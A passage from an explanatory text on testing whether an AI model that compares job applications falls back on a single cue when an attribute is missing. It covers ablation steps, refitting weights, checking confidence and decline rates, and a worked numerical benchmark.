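An employer can test for a single-cue fallback by removing one attribute at a time from pairs of past applications and comparing the model's choices with what the remaining cues justify. Past applicants are useful because the employer knows how well they performed and how the attributes go together among real candidates. The test could go like this:

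1. Show the model many pairs of complete files, in both orders, and fit a weight for each attribute and for coming first.
2. Remove one attribute from both files in every pair and put an irrelevant sentence of similar length in its place. Fit the weights again.
3. Add the same sentence to the complete files without removing anything, to check whether the sentence alone changes the choices.
4. Ask for the probability that each choice is right.
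5. Repeat the test with permission to decline, and record how often the model does.
6. Put the attribute back and remove the next one.

The employer should fit the weights to choices the model had to make. If the model can decline, it may choose only in the easy cases, and the weights will describe only those cases.

The formula for missing cues then gives a benchmark. Suppose the ideal weights are 0.6 for the test score, 0.2 for references and 0.1 for the university, and each pair of these cues has a correlation of 0.5. With the bell-curve assumption used earlier, removing the test score should have these effects:

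| | Complete files | Test score removed |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on references | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Weight on university | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Average confidence if the model always chooses | 79% | 71% |
| Pairs in which it should decline | 56% | 79% |

The last row uses the earlier 83% threshold, which applies when the loss from a wrong choice is five times the gain from a right one.

The fitted weights also depend on how consistent the model's choices are, so the employer should compare the ratio of the university's weight to the references' weight with and without the test score. Here, that ratio should rise from one half to three quarters when the score is missing. If it stays at one half, the model isn't using the remaining cues to estimate the missing score. If it rises to two, the model relies on the university far more than the missing score can justify. A model with the right weights is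 still overconfident if it reports 79% confidence after losing the test score.

Removing one attribute at a time can miss a fallback that appears only when several are gone, so the employer should also remove attributes in pairs. This matters most when two attributes overlap. If the second referee copied the first, removing either reference alone loses no information, and the employer must remove both to see how the model's output changes without them.

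If years of experience have little to do with which university a candidate attended, removing them should hardly change the university's weight. If that weight rises as much as it does when the test score is removed, the model is falling back on the same cue whichever attribute is missing, rather than using the university to estimate the missing one.
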